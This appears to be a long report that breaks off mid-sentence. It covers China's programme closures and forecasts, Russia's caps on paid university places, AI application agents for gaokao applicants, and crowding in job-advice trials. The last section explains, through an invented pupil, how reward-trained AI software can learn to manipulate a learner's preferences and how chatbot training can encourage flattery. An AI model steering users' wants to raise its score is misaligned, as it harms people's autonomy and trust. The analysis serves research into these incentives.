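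The industry ministry also makes forecasts. In its plan for 2020 to 2022, *产业人才需求预测工作实施方案（2020—2022年）*, it admitted that such forecasting suffered from unclear concepts, weak data and poor methods of analysis. Chen (陈, 2025) reports in *高校学科专业“新陈代谢”正在加速* that by 2025 the ministry was examining 26 strategic fields, such as computer chips and machine tools, and had recommended 24 areas for new programmes. Its forecasts may have improved a great deal by then, but outsiders would have to compare its published forecasts with what happened to find out.

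Forecasts and employment figures are likely to matter more. The new five-year plan for education includes improvements to the platform and a system of red and yellow cards based on graduates' employment, according to China Youth Daily's *打开就业市场“黑匣子” 供需适配是正解* (2026). In September 2026 Du Jiangfeng, a vice-minister of education, said a pilot in eight provinces and cities to fit majors to local industry would go nationwide. Lin (林, 2026) quotes him in *多所高校密集调整院系专业，未来学科专业如何调整* as calling graduate employment an important consideration in planning majors and enrolment.

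### How many programmes opened and closed

The official counts of undergraduate programmes overlap, but all of them show more programmes stopping than starting.

| Period | Added | Suspended or closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–25 | 10,200 | 12,200 |
| Two years to August 2025 | 3,715 | 6,638 |
| Changes announced in April 2025 | 1,839 | 3,648 |

The five-year totals come from Ou (欧, 2026), in *教育部发布2026年本科专业目录*, an article on the catalogue of majors that the ministry published in April 2026. Universities adjusted more than 30% of their programmes over the five years, including a record of more than 10% in the latest year. The catalogue lists 883 majors, and 473 of them appear on the provinces' lists of needed and oversupplied majors.

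Suspensions matter more to applicants than formal closures do. *多所高校撤销管理学专业，管理学专业迎来一轮调整潮* (Lin 林, 2026) reports that Shanghai University of Finance and Economics applied in July 2026 to close four programmes that had taken no new students for five years, so applicants had lost those options around 2021. Adding suspensions to closures may also count some programmes twice. But closures can still disrupt people already in a programme. *被撤销的5345个专业点* (Wu 吴, 2026) describes teachers looking for other courses to teach and students hurrying to change direction.

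The national platform can have had little influence on most of these decisions, because its trial run began only in August 2025. Officials and universities had already removed thousands of options without needing AI, using employment rates, provincial lists and committee meetings.

### What has changed since the 1960s

The planners of the Mediterranean Regional Project had to rely on old censuses and made forecasts up to fifteen years ahead. Chinese officials can use recent recruitment data and have revised the catalogue every year since 2024, so they can notice a mistake much sooner.

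Like the earlier planners, though, they start from a target the state has chosen. Sichuan University's new major in semiconductor equipment is the first of its kind in the country. Xinhua's *China adds new university majors to support national strategic needs* (2026) quotes a dean there who says it will support self-reliance across the whole chip industry. A government may have good reasons to want that, but the number of engineers it needs depends partly on how long it keeps paying for new factories, which recruitment data cannot predict. A student who enrols in 2026 is relying on the policy to last at least until 2030.

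### Whether faster approval makes forecasts more accurate

Futao Huang, who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, told Times Higher Education that demand had often changed by the time a new major got through the old approval process. Same-year approval removes most of that delay, but the degree still takes four to five years, according to the ministry's catalogue, *普通高等学校本科专业目录（2025年）* (2025).

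If approval used to take two years, the first graduates would have looked for work six years after the forecast, whereas now they do so after four. If the average error in Meagher and Pang's Australian forecasts grew in a straight line, from 8% after one year to 20% after eight, it would be about 17% after six years and 13% after four. By this rough estimate, fast approval removes about a fifth of the error. This helps, but 13% is still a large error for someone deciding how many places to offer.

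In *27 new majors aim to bolster skilled talent* (Zou, 2026), a ministry official acknowledged that demand in fields such as drones and robotics was growing faster than a three- to four-year training cycle could meet. The 27 new vocational majors will take their first students in 2027, so even those on three-year courses will not graduate until 2030.

Yearly revision can also make matters worse if officials forget about students still enrolled. Suppose an industry hires 1,000 new graduates of a four-year degree every year, but universities supply only 600. Each year officials compare the previous year's graduates with the 1,000 jobs and change the next intake by half the difference.

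| Year | New students | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 6 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| 12 | 400 | 1,600 |

In year 6 the industry gets exactly the number of graduates it needs, but 1,700 students are starting the course, and in year 10 they will compete for 1,000 jobs. Demand has not changed, but the officials kept responding to the same shortage without counting the students they had already admitted to fill it. If they had kept the intake at 1,000 from year 2 onwards, supply would have matched demand from year 6. A platform with universities' enrolment data could easily take the students already admitted into account, though the ministry has not explained whether it does. Red and yellow cards based only on graduates' employment would not take them into account.

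Something similar may be happening with low-altitude technology, which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft. In September 2024 the ministry guided six universities to set up a major in it. A year later, Zou reported that 120 universities were preparing to add it in 2026. Even if the first students enrolled in 2025, nobody will know how graduates fare until 2029, so the other universities were copying a programme with no employment record. Some may have good reasons, such as a drone manufacturer nearby, but each one's forecast of its graduates' prospects depends on what the others do.

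A central ministry has an advantage here over competing careers advisers, because it can see all the applications to open courses and turn some down before the courses start. Officials have warned universities several times against copying one another. This suggests that officials see the danger of crowding, but also that universities still have reasons to follow the latest list of priorities.

### Civil engineering after the property boom

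Civil engineering shows how a field can go from expansion to closures. The ministry's *2020-2021学年初全国普通专科分专业大类学生数* (2021) covers junior colleges, which mostly offer three-year courses. In civil engineering and architecture, 51% more students entered than graduated (414,306 against 274,108). Most of that growth came from a general expansion of the colleges, since entrants across all subjects outnumbered graduates by 39%. If civil engineering had grown at the same rate as the colleges overall, it would have had about 33,000 fewer entrants.

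China's long property boom ended in 2021, after the government limited how much developers could borrow. Students who started three-year courses in autumn 2020 graduated into the slump in 2023. The ministry's table covers enrolment, not jobs, so it can't show how many of them found building work. By June 2026, the commentator Ma Jiangbo's self-published column *罕见信号，部分管理类专业正在被高校集体“抛弃”* listed civil engineering among the fields that universities were cutting or provinces were warning about (马江博说趋势, 2026).

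A platform with live vacancy data would probably not have prevented this. In 2020 it would have shown plenty of construction jobs, and a forecaster who extended the trend would have recommended training more civil engineers. A better forecast would have required predicting both the borrowing limits and how badly developers would cope with them. Closing courses in 2026 carries the same risk, because it will reduce the number of new civil engineers from about 2030, when demand may have changed again.

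Closures are also a poor guide to how much a subject pays. Ma cites figures from the research firm MyCOS, which found that bachelor's graduates of 2025 earned an average of 6,435 yuan a month half a year after graduating. Graduates in communications engineering earned 7,249 yuan and those in information and computing science 6,831, although some universities were closing both majors. Ma argues that universities are dropping weak versions of these courses rather than the subjects themselves. That seems plausible, since a national average can hide large differences between universities, but it means applicants can't treat a closure at one university as a forecast for the whole field.

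### The case for intervening

The ministry expects 12.99 million people to graduate in 2027, about 10% more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China expects to have 12.99 mln college graduates in 2027* (2026). Many graduates cannot find suitable work, while manufacturers and digital firms report shortages of workers. A university that keeps an outdated course open so that its lecturers have something to teach is also steering students, who may waste four years on it. New programmes can also widen choice. The 2026 additions include art therapy and tai chi as well as robotics, and a parent in Beijing told Xinhua that the new majors would probably be popular.

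Moving students between subjects can solve only part of the mismatch. Lin Wei, a former education official in Jiangsu who wants universities' plans to depend strictly on employment, told China Youth Daily that the supply of graduates was for now growing faster than the number of good jobs in emerging industries. If so, sending more students into those industries will leave some of them without the jobs they trained for. Better forecasts would also not fill every vacancy. Wang Zhenhong, a former head of a vocational university, pointed out that some vacancies exist because people don't want the work.

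Huang thought the platform could be powerful if universities kept real freedom to interpret its forecasts, and warned that data quality would be critical. These conditions are connected, because a university has a reason to report high employment rates if its province suspends programmes with low ones. The platform's forecasts may then be based on inflated figures. A university with more freedom could also keep a course open when it knows something missing from the data, such as a local employer's plans. But it could use the same freedom to protect a course that benefits its staff more than its students.

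Even the state-run China Daily has published doubts. In *Revised majors catalog tries to address key question of AI era* (Li, 2026), commentator Li Yang warned against "overfitting to the present", borrowing the machine-learning term for a model that follows its current data too closely. "Today's hot field can become tomorrow's glut," Li wrote. Software engineering may already be an example. *高教资讯* (2026), a higher-education digest from the University of Jinan, names it as a popular field that expanded blindly and produced too many graduates. Li also noted that universities can announce a new major much faster than they can find professors to teach it. Li recommends protecting mathematics, physics, philosophy and other basic subjects, which remain useful when particular jobs disappear.

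Universities can also make mistakes easier to correct by letting students change majors. Ma reports that in June 2026 Tianjin University removed all limits on the number of transfers. At Zhaoqing University, however, 122 of the 319 students who changed majors had to drop back at least a year.

### Russia's cap on paid places

Russia has removed options more directly. In late 2025 its government gave itself the power to cap the number of fee-paying students in 40 fields. Most are in areas such as economics, law, psychology and journalism, but the list also includes mining and oil and gas engineering. T-invariant's *Social Engineers Have Halted the Social Elevator* reports that the science and education minister, Valery Falkov, announced on 22 December that universities would cut 45,000 paid places for 2026–27, about 13% of the total.

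In 2026 Falkov gave the final cut as 47,000 paid places, again 13%, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Cuts 47K Paid University Places, Targeting Law and Economics*. The 45,000 he announced in December was most likely the plan for the same cut. The article describes those 45,000 places as state-funded, which would mean two separate cuts, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Falkov made the December announcement shortly after the government approved its rules on paid enrolment, and both figures imply a starting total of roughly 350,000 to 360,000 places. He has also said that his ministry is trying to increase free places for engineers.

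Falkov justified the policy by saying that the labour market has "no need for such universal higher education", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia no longer needs so many graduates, country’s education minister warns*. None of these reports mentions an AI system or a published forecast behind the cuts. If he is wrong about demand, outsiders will have even less to check than they do in China.

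Paid places had been a way for students to avoid the state's priorities. T-invariant found that 58% of graduates of Russia's leading schools took state-funded university places in 2017, while 30% paid for themselves. By 2025 the shares were 38% and 52%, and at schools that specialise in economics three-quarters paid. A Russian scholar of higher education told the outlet that the government was blocking other subjects instead of making engineering attractive. When a Chinese university closes its marketing degree, an applicant with good enough marks can still study marketing at another university. Russia's cap reduces places in a field nationwide, so some applicants who would have paid for an economics degree will not find a place at any Russian university.

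## AI advisers for Chinese university applicants

The Chinese state decides which degree programmes exist, but applicants must still choose among the thousands that remain. In 2026, 12.9 million people registered for the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). On 10 June, as the exam was ending, Alibaba launched a free AI agent (software that works through a task in several steps) in its Qwen app to help them apply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance launched rival services at about the same time, according to Zhang's *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (2026). On 13 June, the education ministry relaunched its own free system, which also gives AI recommendations.

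### From a score to a ranked list

Admission depends almost entirely on an applicant's score and her rank within her province. *From Scores to Careers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Once the scores come out, applicants have about a week to submit an ordered list of programmes. Some provinces have raised the limit from between six and ten choices to up to 112. A government computer goes through the applicants from the highest score down and gives each one the first programme on her list that still has a place. A programme's cut-off is the score of the last person admitted, which nobody knows when applicants submit their lists.

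The application tools mainly try to predict those cut-offs. A family enters the student's score, provincial rank, exam subjects and preferences such as region. Quark, an Alibaba browser that offered such a tool several years before the 2026 agents, sorts universities by the student's chance of getting in. For a sample applicant in Henan province with 600 points and a rank of 23,638, it listed 16 universities as hard to reach, 46 as realistic and 447 as safe. The family could then see each programme's tuition, past cut-offs and estimated chance of admission, narrow the list and produce a finished form.

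This is mostly a forecast of what other applicants will do. But the ministry's system also draws on employment data and graduate surveys, and anyone can ask a chatbot which majors lead to work, so a guess about the labour market can easily affect the list too.

The companies offer these services for free because they want users. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) describes a contest to embed their models in everyday services, following expensive marketing campaigns earlier in the year. The gaokao brings them millions of eighteen-year-olds and their parents within a few weeks. The companies therefore have good reason to avoid embarrassing errors, but they also have reason to please families in July, years before students find out whether their courses suited them.

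Zhang cites the market research firm iiMedia, which expected the tools to have more than 92 million users in 2026. That is about seven for every registered candidate, so the figure must include relatives or younger pupils, or count people who used several apps more than once. According to iiMedia, 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft a plan, which would be about 10 million people. Xinhua cites media reports that more than 10 million users opened Baidu's assistant on a single day in June 2025. These figures count different things but all suggest very wide use, though none shows how many applicants submitted the list a tool gave them.

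### Families who could not pay a consultant

Private consultants charge thousands or tens of thousands of yuan for individual advice, and Xinhua notes that some have only brief training. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) includes an interview with a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant and used several free chatbots instead. His family had known only about universities near their home in Shanxi province, and the chatbots showed him universities elsewhere in China that his son's score might get him into. The son hoped to study in Shenzhen, so in this case the chatbots added options that the family already had a reason to want.

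There is good evidence from other countries that this kind of help can work. Dai and Liu (2026), in *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, cite a field experiment in Chile in which applicants learned their personal chances of admission. It raised the probability of getting a place by 44% among students who had previously been left without one, and the government extended the policy nationwide. General information has a weaker record. In an American experiment they also cite, telling families about financial aid had no effect unless somebody helped them fill in the form.

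Others were more cautious. An IT worker told Zhang that AI was fine for planning a holiday but not accurate enough for a university application. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator who generally favours the tools, acknowledged that they sometimes invent majors. A teacher in Tianjin warned Xinhua that they may miss the latest guidance or misread the rules. A final-year student at his school planned to use AI to find universities that matched her rank, but to trust her teachers and parents if they disagreed with it. She thought the software could not understand her personality or her family's plans for her employment.

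CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that Chinese education experts warn reliance on AI tools could produce a surge in similar applications. This is harder to guard against than a false statement about a university, which a family can check, because each list may look sensible to the family that submits it.

### What families did with Quark

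Chen and colleagues interviewed 32 students, parents and experts about Quark before the new agents appeared. They found that parents were the main users and that students took little part. Quark focused on making good use of the exam result and helped little with long-term career goals. Some consultancies used AI irresponsibly, so paying for a human consultant did not guarantee a careful second opinion. They also concluded that, although Quark was free, differences in parents' awareness, technical skill and resources could widen existing inequalities.

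Thirty-two interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the 2026 agents can hold a longer conversation than a tool that mainly filters universities. The finding about parents still matters, because if a father enters his own preferred cities and majors, the software will rank programmes by what he wants, and his eighteen-year-old may see only the resulting list, labelled "personalised". An agent could ask the student to answer separately and show the family where the answers differ, though some parents might fill in both sets.

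Dai and Liu simulated what happens when advice concentrates on the exam score. A DeepSeek language model played 90 applicants, who had family backgrounds taken from a national survey and chose among real programmes in one province. Each applicant listed eight programmes, then revised the list after hearing from a parent and a teacher, and again after reading twenty real online items about applications. The online items did not improve the lists and made the simulated applicants report more anxiety. Then a mentor who knew only the applicant's score and rank, and past admission ranks, said which choices were realistic.

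| Simulated result | Before the mentor's advice | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants who got a place | 90% | 99% |
| Applicants from poorer families who got a place | 80% | 97% |
| Realistic choices that included a major the applicant liked | 79% | 59% |
| Poorer applicants with a place whose programme included a major they liked | 92% | 66% |
| Average yearly tuition for poorer applicants with a place | 6,111 yuan | 7,903 yuan |

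The advice nearly closed the gap in admissions between rich and poor, but poorer applicants ended up with higher fees and less interesting courses. All eight applicants who gained a place went into programmes without a major they liked. One said she had followed only part of the advice, because most of her safe options were private colleges her family could not afford.

These answers came from a model rather than real teenagers, so the effect sizes may be quite wrong. The mentor also had no information about interests or money, whereas the commercial tools ask about preferences. A tool that weighed those preferences properly might avoid much of the harm. Still, the simulation shows how an adviser can improve the number it tracks while leaving the student worse off in ways it does not track. A company that advertised its admission rate would have an incentive to do the same.

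### Which subjects and universities chatbots suggest

Quark starts from a database of programmes, but a general chatbot can suggest a subject nobody mentioned. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) put 100 questions about study, careers, start-ups and investments to 11 models and asked for five ranked recommendations each time. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. It was in nearly every list about what to study or what company to start, in 61% of career lists and in 41% of investment lists.

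That could be good advice. Nobody has an authoritative standard for how often AI should appear, so the researchers call this result "prominence" and use "bias" only for two tests in which they had something to compare the answers with.

In one test, the models estimated salaries for jobs in American government records. They overestimated pay by 11% for jobs with AI-related titles and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs without them. The researchers then swapped the titles within 495 matched pairs without changing any other details. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7% more.

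The benchmark may exaggerate the error because the records give the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for an occupation in an area, which can miss any extra that firms pay AI specialists. The other test avoids this problem because it used counts. Models estimated how many degrees and certificates American colleges had awarded in AI and in neighbouring computing subjects, and their overestimates were about 28% larger for AI. In both tests, all 11 models were biased in the same direction. An applicant who asks a second chatbot to check the first may therefore get the same bias again and mistake it for confirmation.

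One of the 11 was a Qwen model from Alibaba, but the researchers tested it without search or other tools, so the result doesn't directly apply to an application agent with admissions data. If the agents share the slant, they would add to the rush into AI that universities have already joined. TechNews' *中國大學擴招集中 AI 領域，專家示警水準參差難就業* (2026) reports that the majors added in 2026 were mostly in AI, and that some analysts expected such degrees to become a new trap for jobseekers.

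Chatbots can also favour particular universities. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models where 360 invented students from 40 countries, varying in gender and wealth, should apply for a master's degree. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and Britain. The models also tended to recommend social sciences to women and engineering and computer science to men, and they repeatedly named the same institutions. The model with the most varied answers suggested 481 universities in total, out of roughly 1,500 in the ranking the researchers used.

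These models were far weaker than the ones Chinese families used in 2026, and a gaokao tool chooses from a fixed national list, so it would not recommend universities in Boston. The repetition is more relevant, because a model trained on a lot of text about a few famous universities may keep suggesting them when a lesser-known one would suit the applicant better.

### Whether advice depends on who asks, and who follows it

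A chatbot's advice may also depend on what it is told about a family's income. In *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026) tested this for decisions such as getting an education, marrying or having a child. They varied the social and economic background of both the person asking and the adviser ChatGPT was told to play. Its advice tended to confirm the choices that low-income groups already make, but to prompt high-income groups to reconsider theirs. Even when it recommended the same choice to both, it gave them different reasons.

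The driver in Guangzhou had the opposite experience, since his chatbots showed him universities he had never considered. Both can be true, because finding universities that match a score is a search through data, while deciding whether a degree is worth the money requires a judgment about what someone in the family's position should do. An adviser is also sometimes right to confirm a poorer family's plans, because the family's constraints are real. But if Chinese application agents followed the same pattern, the families who most needed new options would be the least likely to hear of them.

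The experiment measured how a person's background affected ChatGPT's advice, but not whether that advice affected anyone's choices. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on choices. In a randomised trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that people easily say yes to this question. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide to the effect of the advice sessions than the 75.6% figure.

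For careers alone, 64.8% said they had followed the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the overall figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, but the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. The trial involved one short conversation and relied on people's own reports. A Chinese applicant has a week to decide, with a deadline and her parents involved, so she could be either more or less likely to follow the advice.

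### A thousand applicants and a hundred places

Suppose 1,000 applicants in a province have almost the same score, and ten programmes within their reach have 100 places each. Left alone, they spread evenly and everyone gets a first choice. An agent then notices that programme A had a low cut-off last year for such a good course, and tells some of the applicants to put it first. The others still spread evenly. If $s$ is the share who follow the agent, the average chance of getting into A for someone who lists it first is

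$$\frac{100}{100 + 900s}$$

| Share who follow the agent | Applicants who put A first | Average chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 190 | 53% |
| 50% | 550 | 18% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10% |

The agent's advice worked very well when one person followed it but poorly when a thousand did. It also hurt applicants who never used it. When 10% of the applicants follow the agent, 90 others still choose A for their own reasons, and about 43 of them lose their place. In reality, places go to the applicants with the highest scores, not by lottery, so the cut-off rises and those just below it lose out. The next year's tool, trained on the new cut-off, may lead applicants to avoid A, and the cut-off may fall again, as in the cobweb cycle in engineering.

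The outcome for the other 900 depends on the rest of their lists. If everyone also lists the other nine programmes, they all get places, but many end up somewhere they like less. If the agent has given everyone the same five programmes and no others, 500 applicants get no place in that round while 500 places stay empty. Long lists therefore protect applicants, provided that the lists differ.

Crowding also makes a list of seemingly safe choices riskier than it looks. An applicant who lists three programmes with an 80% chance each might calculate her risk of missing all three as 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. That is right only if the three results are independent. If the agent recommends the same three programmes to everyone with her rank, their cut-offs rise together, and her risk could be close to 20% or higher.

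A single adviser can already influence applicants' choices in China. Dai and Liu cite a study that found measurable shifts in the admission ranks for journalism after one influencer commented on the subject. Their own simulation could not detect crowding because they scored every list against fixed cut-offs, which would change if thousands of people took the mentor's advice.

An agent with many users could reduce the problem by counting how many it has already sent to each programme. In the example, it could send 100 people to each of the ten, and everyone would get in. Dai and Liu's simulation gives some hope that this need not make applicants' lists much worse. When the model wrote each applicant's first list again, 52% of the programmes were different but the lists were about equally good, so there may be many good lists for the same score.

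But an agent that spreads applicants across programmes has to decide who hears about programme A. It would withhold the best option from 900 applicants for the sake of the group, though most families would expect an adviser to work for their child. It could instead tell everyone about A and show how many users with similar scores have already listed it. That respects the family's right to decide, but some would bluff by listing a programme early to deter others.

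### Trials with unemployed people

Economists have tested crowding among job seekers, who compete for vacancies as applicants compete for university places. Online advice can help when few people receive it. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* describes a British experiment in which Belot, Kircher and Muller gave long-term unemployed people automatic suggestions of other occupations that might suit them. Participants searched more widely, and the effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings target were positive. These two effects were statistically significant among people who had searched at least once. An earlier trial by the same economists found that such suggestions tended to lead to more job interviews.

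In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) tested what happens as more people receive advice. Their trial covered everyone receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark, about 92,000 people, who had to log in to the state's job site at least once a week. Some saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in their chosen occupations. Others saw up to three alternative occupations, based on the moves that unemployed people had made most often in 2013–16. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of people in some regions than in others.

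| Region | Hours and earnings of advised people over the next year |
|---|---|
| Fewer than half of job seekers advised | 8.5–9.5% higher than the control group, for either kind of advice alone |
| More than three-quarters advised | About the same as the control group |

The benefit disappeared when nearly everyone got advice. People applied for the occupations suggested to them, so in regions where most people were advised, they competed with each other for the same ones. People who got no advice did not suffer and may have gained a little, because competition eased in the occupations that the others had left. Averaged over all regions, the advice seemed to have little effect, so an ordinary trial would have missed both the benefit and the crowding.

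An older Danish programme that pushed unemployed people to search for work harmed a different group, the job seekers outside it. Gautier, Muller and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, found that these people took longer to find jobs once the programme began in their region. Their model implied that running it on a large scale would leave the country worse off, even though an ordinary comparison of participants with non-participants would have made it look worthwhile. The kind of help may explain the difference. Pushing people to search harder sends more applicants after jobs that others also want, while tailored advice steers similar people towards the same new options. Altmann and colleagues suspect that this is a basic problem of tailored advice, because people with similar profiles get similar recommendations.

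Two larger experiments had less worrying results. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel et al., 2024) reports a trial of about 1.2 million people that tested a system directing French job seekers to firms that were likely to hire. Encouragement to use the system raised women's job-finding rate by about 2%. *How Can AI Improve Search and Matching?* (Le Barbanchon et al., 2023) tested personal recommendations on Sweden's largest online job board. Employment over the following six months was about 0.6% higher among people who received them, with only limited congestion.

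The Swedish system recommended individual vacancies based on what each person had clicked on, which probably spread people more widely than a short list of common occupations would. This is encouraging for application agents that vary their advice. But the system also had only a small effect on employment, and advice that changes few outcomes will not crowd many people out. The Danish trial changed only the number of people who got advice, so it can't show whether more varied advice would have preserved the gains in the busiest regions. Altmann and colleagues recommend giving each kind of advice to the people it helps most and limiting the total number of people advised. Suggestions of other occupations helped most for people who had been looking in fields with poor prospects.

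Compelling people looks riskier than advising them. A study by van der Klaauw and Vethaak, cited by Altmann and colleagues, found that requiring people to search more broadly for work may even reduce their chances of finding it.

Crowding is probably more likely in university admissions than in the job market. An employer who gets several good applicants may hire two of them, and filling a vacancy in March instead of June benefits everyone. The number of university places is fixed before applicants submit their lists, so an applicant who gets a place through better advice usually takes it from someone else. Better advice can still fill places that would have stayed empty and match people to courses they prefer, but it cannot give every user of a popular agent an advantage over the others.

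### Finding out whether applications converged

No published study appears to have measured whether the 2026 applications converged. The experts' warning was a prediction, made while families were still choosing. Provincial authorities hold every list and could check it with a simple index. For applicants with similar scores, let $p_i$ be the share who put programme $i$ first. Then

$$H = \sum_i p_i^2$$

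is the chance that two of them, picked at random, made the same first choice. In the invented province it is 0.10 when nobody uses the agent, about 0.33 when half follow it and 1 when everyone does. If $H$ rose between 2025 and 2026 in most score bands, the experts' worry would look justified.

It would not prove that the agents were responsible, because the state closed and opened thousands of programmes in the same period and influencers kept giving advice. The companies could learn more by running experiments. Alibaba, for example, could show a random half of its users in one province how many others were considering each programme, then check whether their lists became more varied and whether more of them got a place they wanted. It would have to publish the result even if the original agent turned out to have led applicants to choose the same programmes.

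How the advised students will fare is also unknown. Most of those who started four-year degrees in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. Even then, simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because families who rely on a free AI agent differ from those who hire a consultant or know a professor. Requests to change major in 2027 could give an earlier indication. A university could ask the students who make these requests who drew up their application lists and whether they had wanted to study their original subject.

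## AI assistants that change what a learner wants

The Chinese application agents worked with each family for about a week, so they mostly had to work with the preferences applicants already had. An assistant that teaches or advises the same learner for years could also change those preferences. Suppose a company runs such an assistant for a region's schools and earns a fee for every pupil who takes up a training place and says she is satisfied with it. The region has 300 places in technical trades and 10 in music. If a pupil wants music, the assistant can look for one of the 10 places or lead her to want a technical trade. The company earns the same fee either way, and changing what she wants may be much easier.

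This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Developers train some recommendation systems by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and repeats those that earn a higher score. If pupils accept more places and complain less after a year of encouraging technical exercises, training will favour those exercises. The score does not show whether a pupil already wanted the place she accepted or the exercises led her to want it.

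### A model with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. The usual model of reinforcement learning has a fixed reward, a number for how good each step is, and the software tries to collect the largest total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward change along with the person. Their model is

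$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of outside situations, such as the course a pupil is taking, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the software. $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, including her preferences, beliefs and moods, and $R_\theta$ is the rating she gives a step when in state $\theta$. The rule $T$ gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind after an action. One action can therefore change both a pupil's course and how she will rate it.

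By Carroll and colleagues' measure, software has influenced a learner if her state of mind develops differently than it would have if the software had done nothing. This includes changes that are only side effects.

There is always a best policy for a fixed reward, but when a person's preferences can change, there may be no policy that they would rank first in every state of mind they could reach. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. For example, a pupil's earlier and later selves can disagree about how the software should treat her, and the model includes no neutral way to decide between them.

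### A pupil who wants to study music

Mira, an invented pupil, wants to study music. Each week the software can steer her towards a technical trade or leave her alone. One week of steering changes what she wants, and the change lasts as long as the steering continues.

| Mira's state of mind | Rating of a week of steering | Rating of a week left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wants music | −10 | +2 |
| Wants the technical trade | +6 | −2 |

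She rates the first week of steering at −10 and every later week at +6. Over $H$ weeks, steering scores

$$-10 + 6(H-1) = 6H - 16$$

and leaving her alone scores $2H$. Steering comes out ahead whenever $H$ is greater than 4. Over a twelve-week term it scores 56 against 24, so software that adds up her ratings as they occur will steer her.

If Mira objected more strongly, steering would only need a longer period to win. If she rated the first week at −100, it would still win over any period of 27 weeks or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two states of mind and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average rating after the change can be clearly higher than the best average available without it, software that sums the person's ratings over a long enough period will bring about the change.

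One might object that if Mira really hated the idea, she should have rated it low enough to stop the software. Carroll and colleagues answer that her later self could then raise its own ratings for the same reason, and the two would keep making their ratings more extreme to override each other.

Judging every week by Mira's first preferences removes the incentive to steer her, since steering then scores $-10H$. But it also blocks growth. The same numbers could describe a seven-year-old who hates reading practice and would rather be left alone, but eventually comes to enjoy books. Most parents would want the school to keep teaching her to read. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples that have identical numbers. In one, software turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. A rule based only on the ratings must treat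 both cases alike, so anyone who wants to allow one and forbid the other needs a view about what is worth wanting.

Relying on a person's first preferences can also trap them. If Mira had first wanted the technical trade and a concert had later drawn her to music, software that judged everything by her first preferences would have steered her back to the trade.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

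Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the software. One of their test cases is Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he is doing nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would dislike the life if he became a poet. The table gives their results for Derek and applies the same objectives to Mira, assuming that she would go on wanting music without the software.

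| Objective | Whose ratings count | Mira | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Steers her if the period exceeds four weeks | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Steers her | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the software | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
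| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the software may not alter how her preferences develop | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |

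The first six objectives can all lead to influence that the person has good reason to object to. Final reward constrains the software least, because Mira's early protests don't count toward the score and steering her raises it even over a single week. Carroll and colleagues think the standard method of training chatbots resembles this objective. People compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which can encourage flattery.

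Initial reward and natural shifts reward both fail Derek because they are based on his ambition, which he would have kept without the assistant, so the assistant pushes him into a life he dislikes and keeps him there. Myopic reward prevents the software from planning a long campaign, but some influence increases the reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the site its readers' trust later, and YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid it. Similarly, a tutor scored on how much a pupil liked today's lesson could replace hard exercises with easy ones. No planning period is therefore safe in every case. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right state of mind, but in a school the designer may be a supplier or a ministry with its own target.

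The last two objectives are too cautious. Constrained real-time reward would stop software from giving a child a love of reading that she would not have developed anyway. ParetoUD lets the software act only if every state of mind the person could reach rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing:

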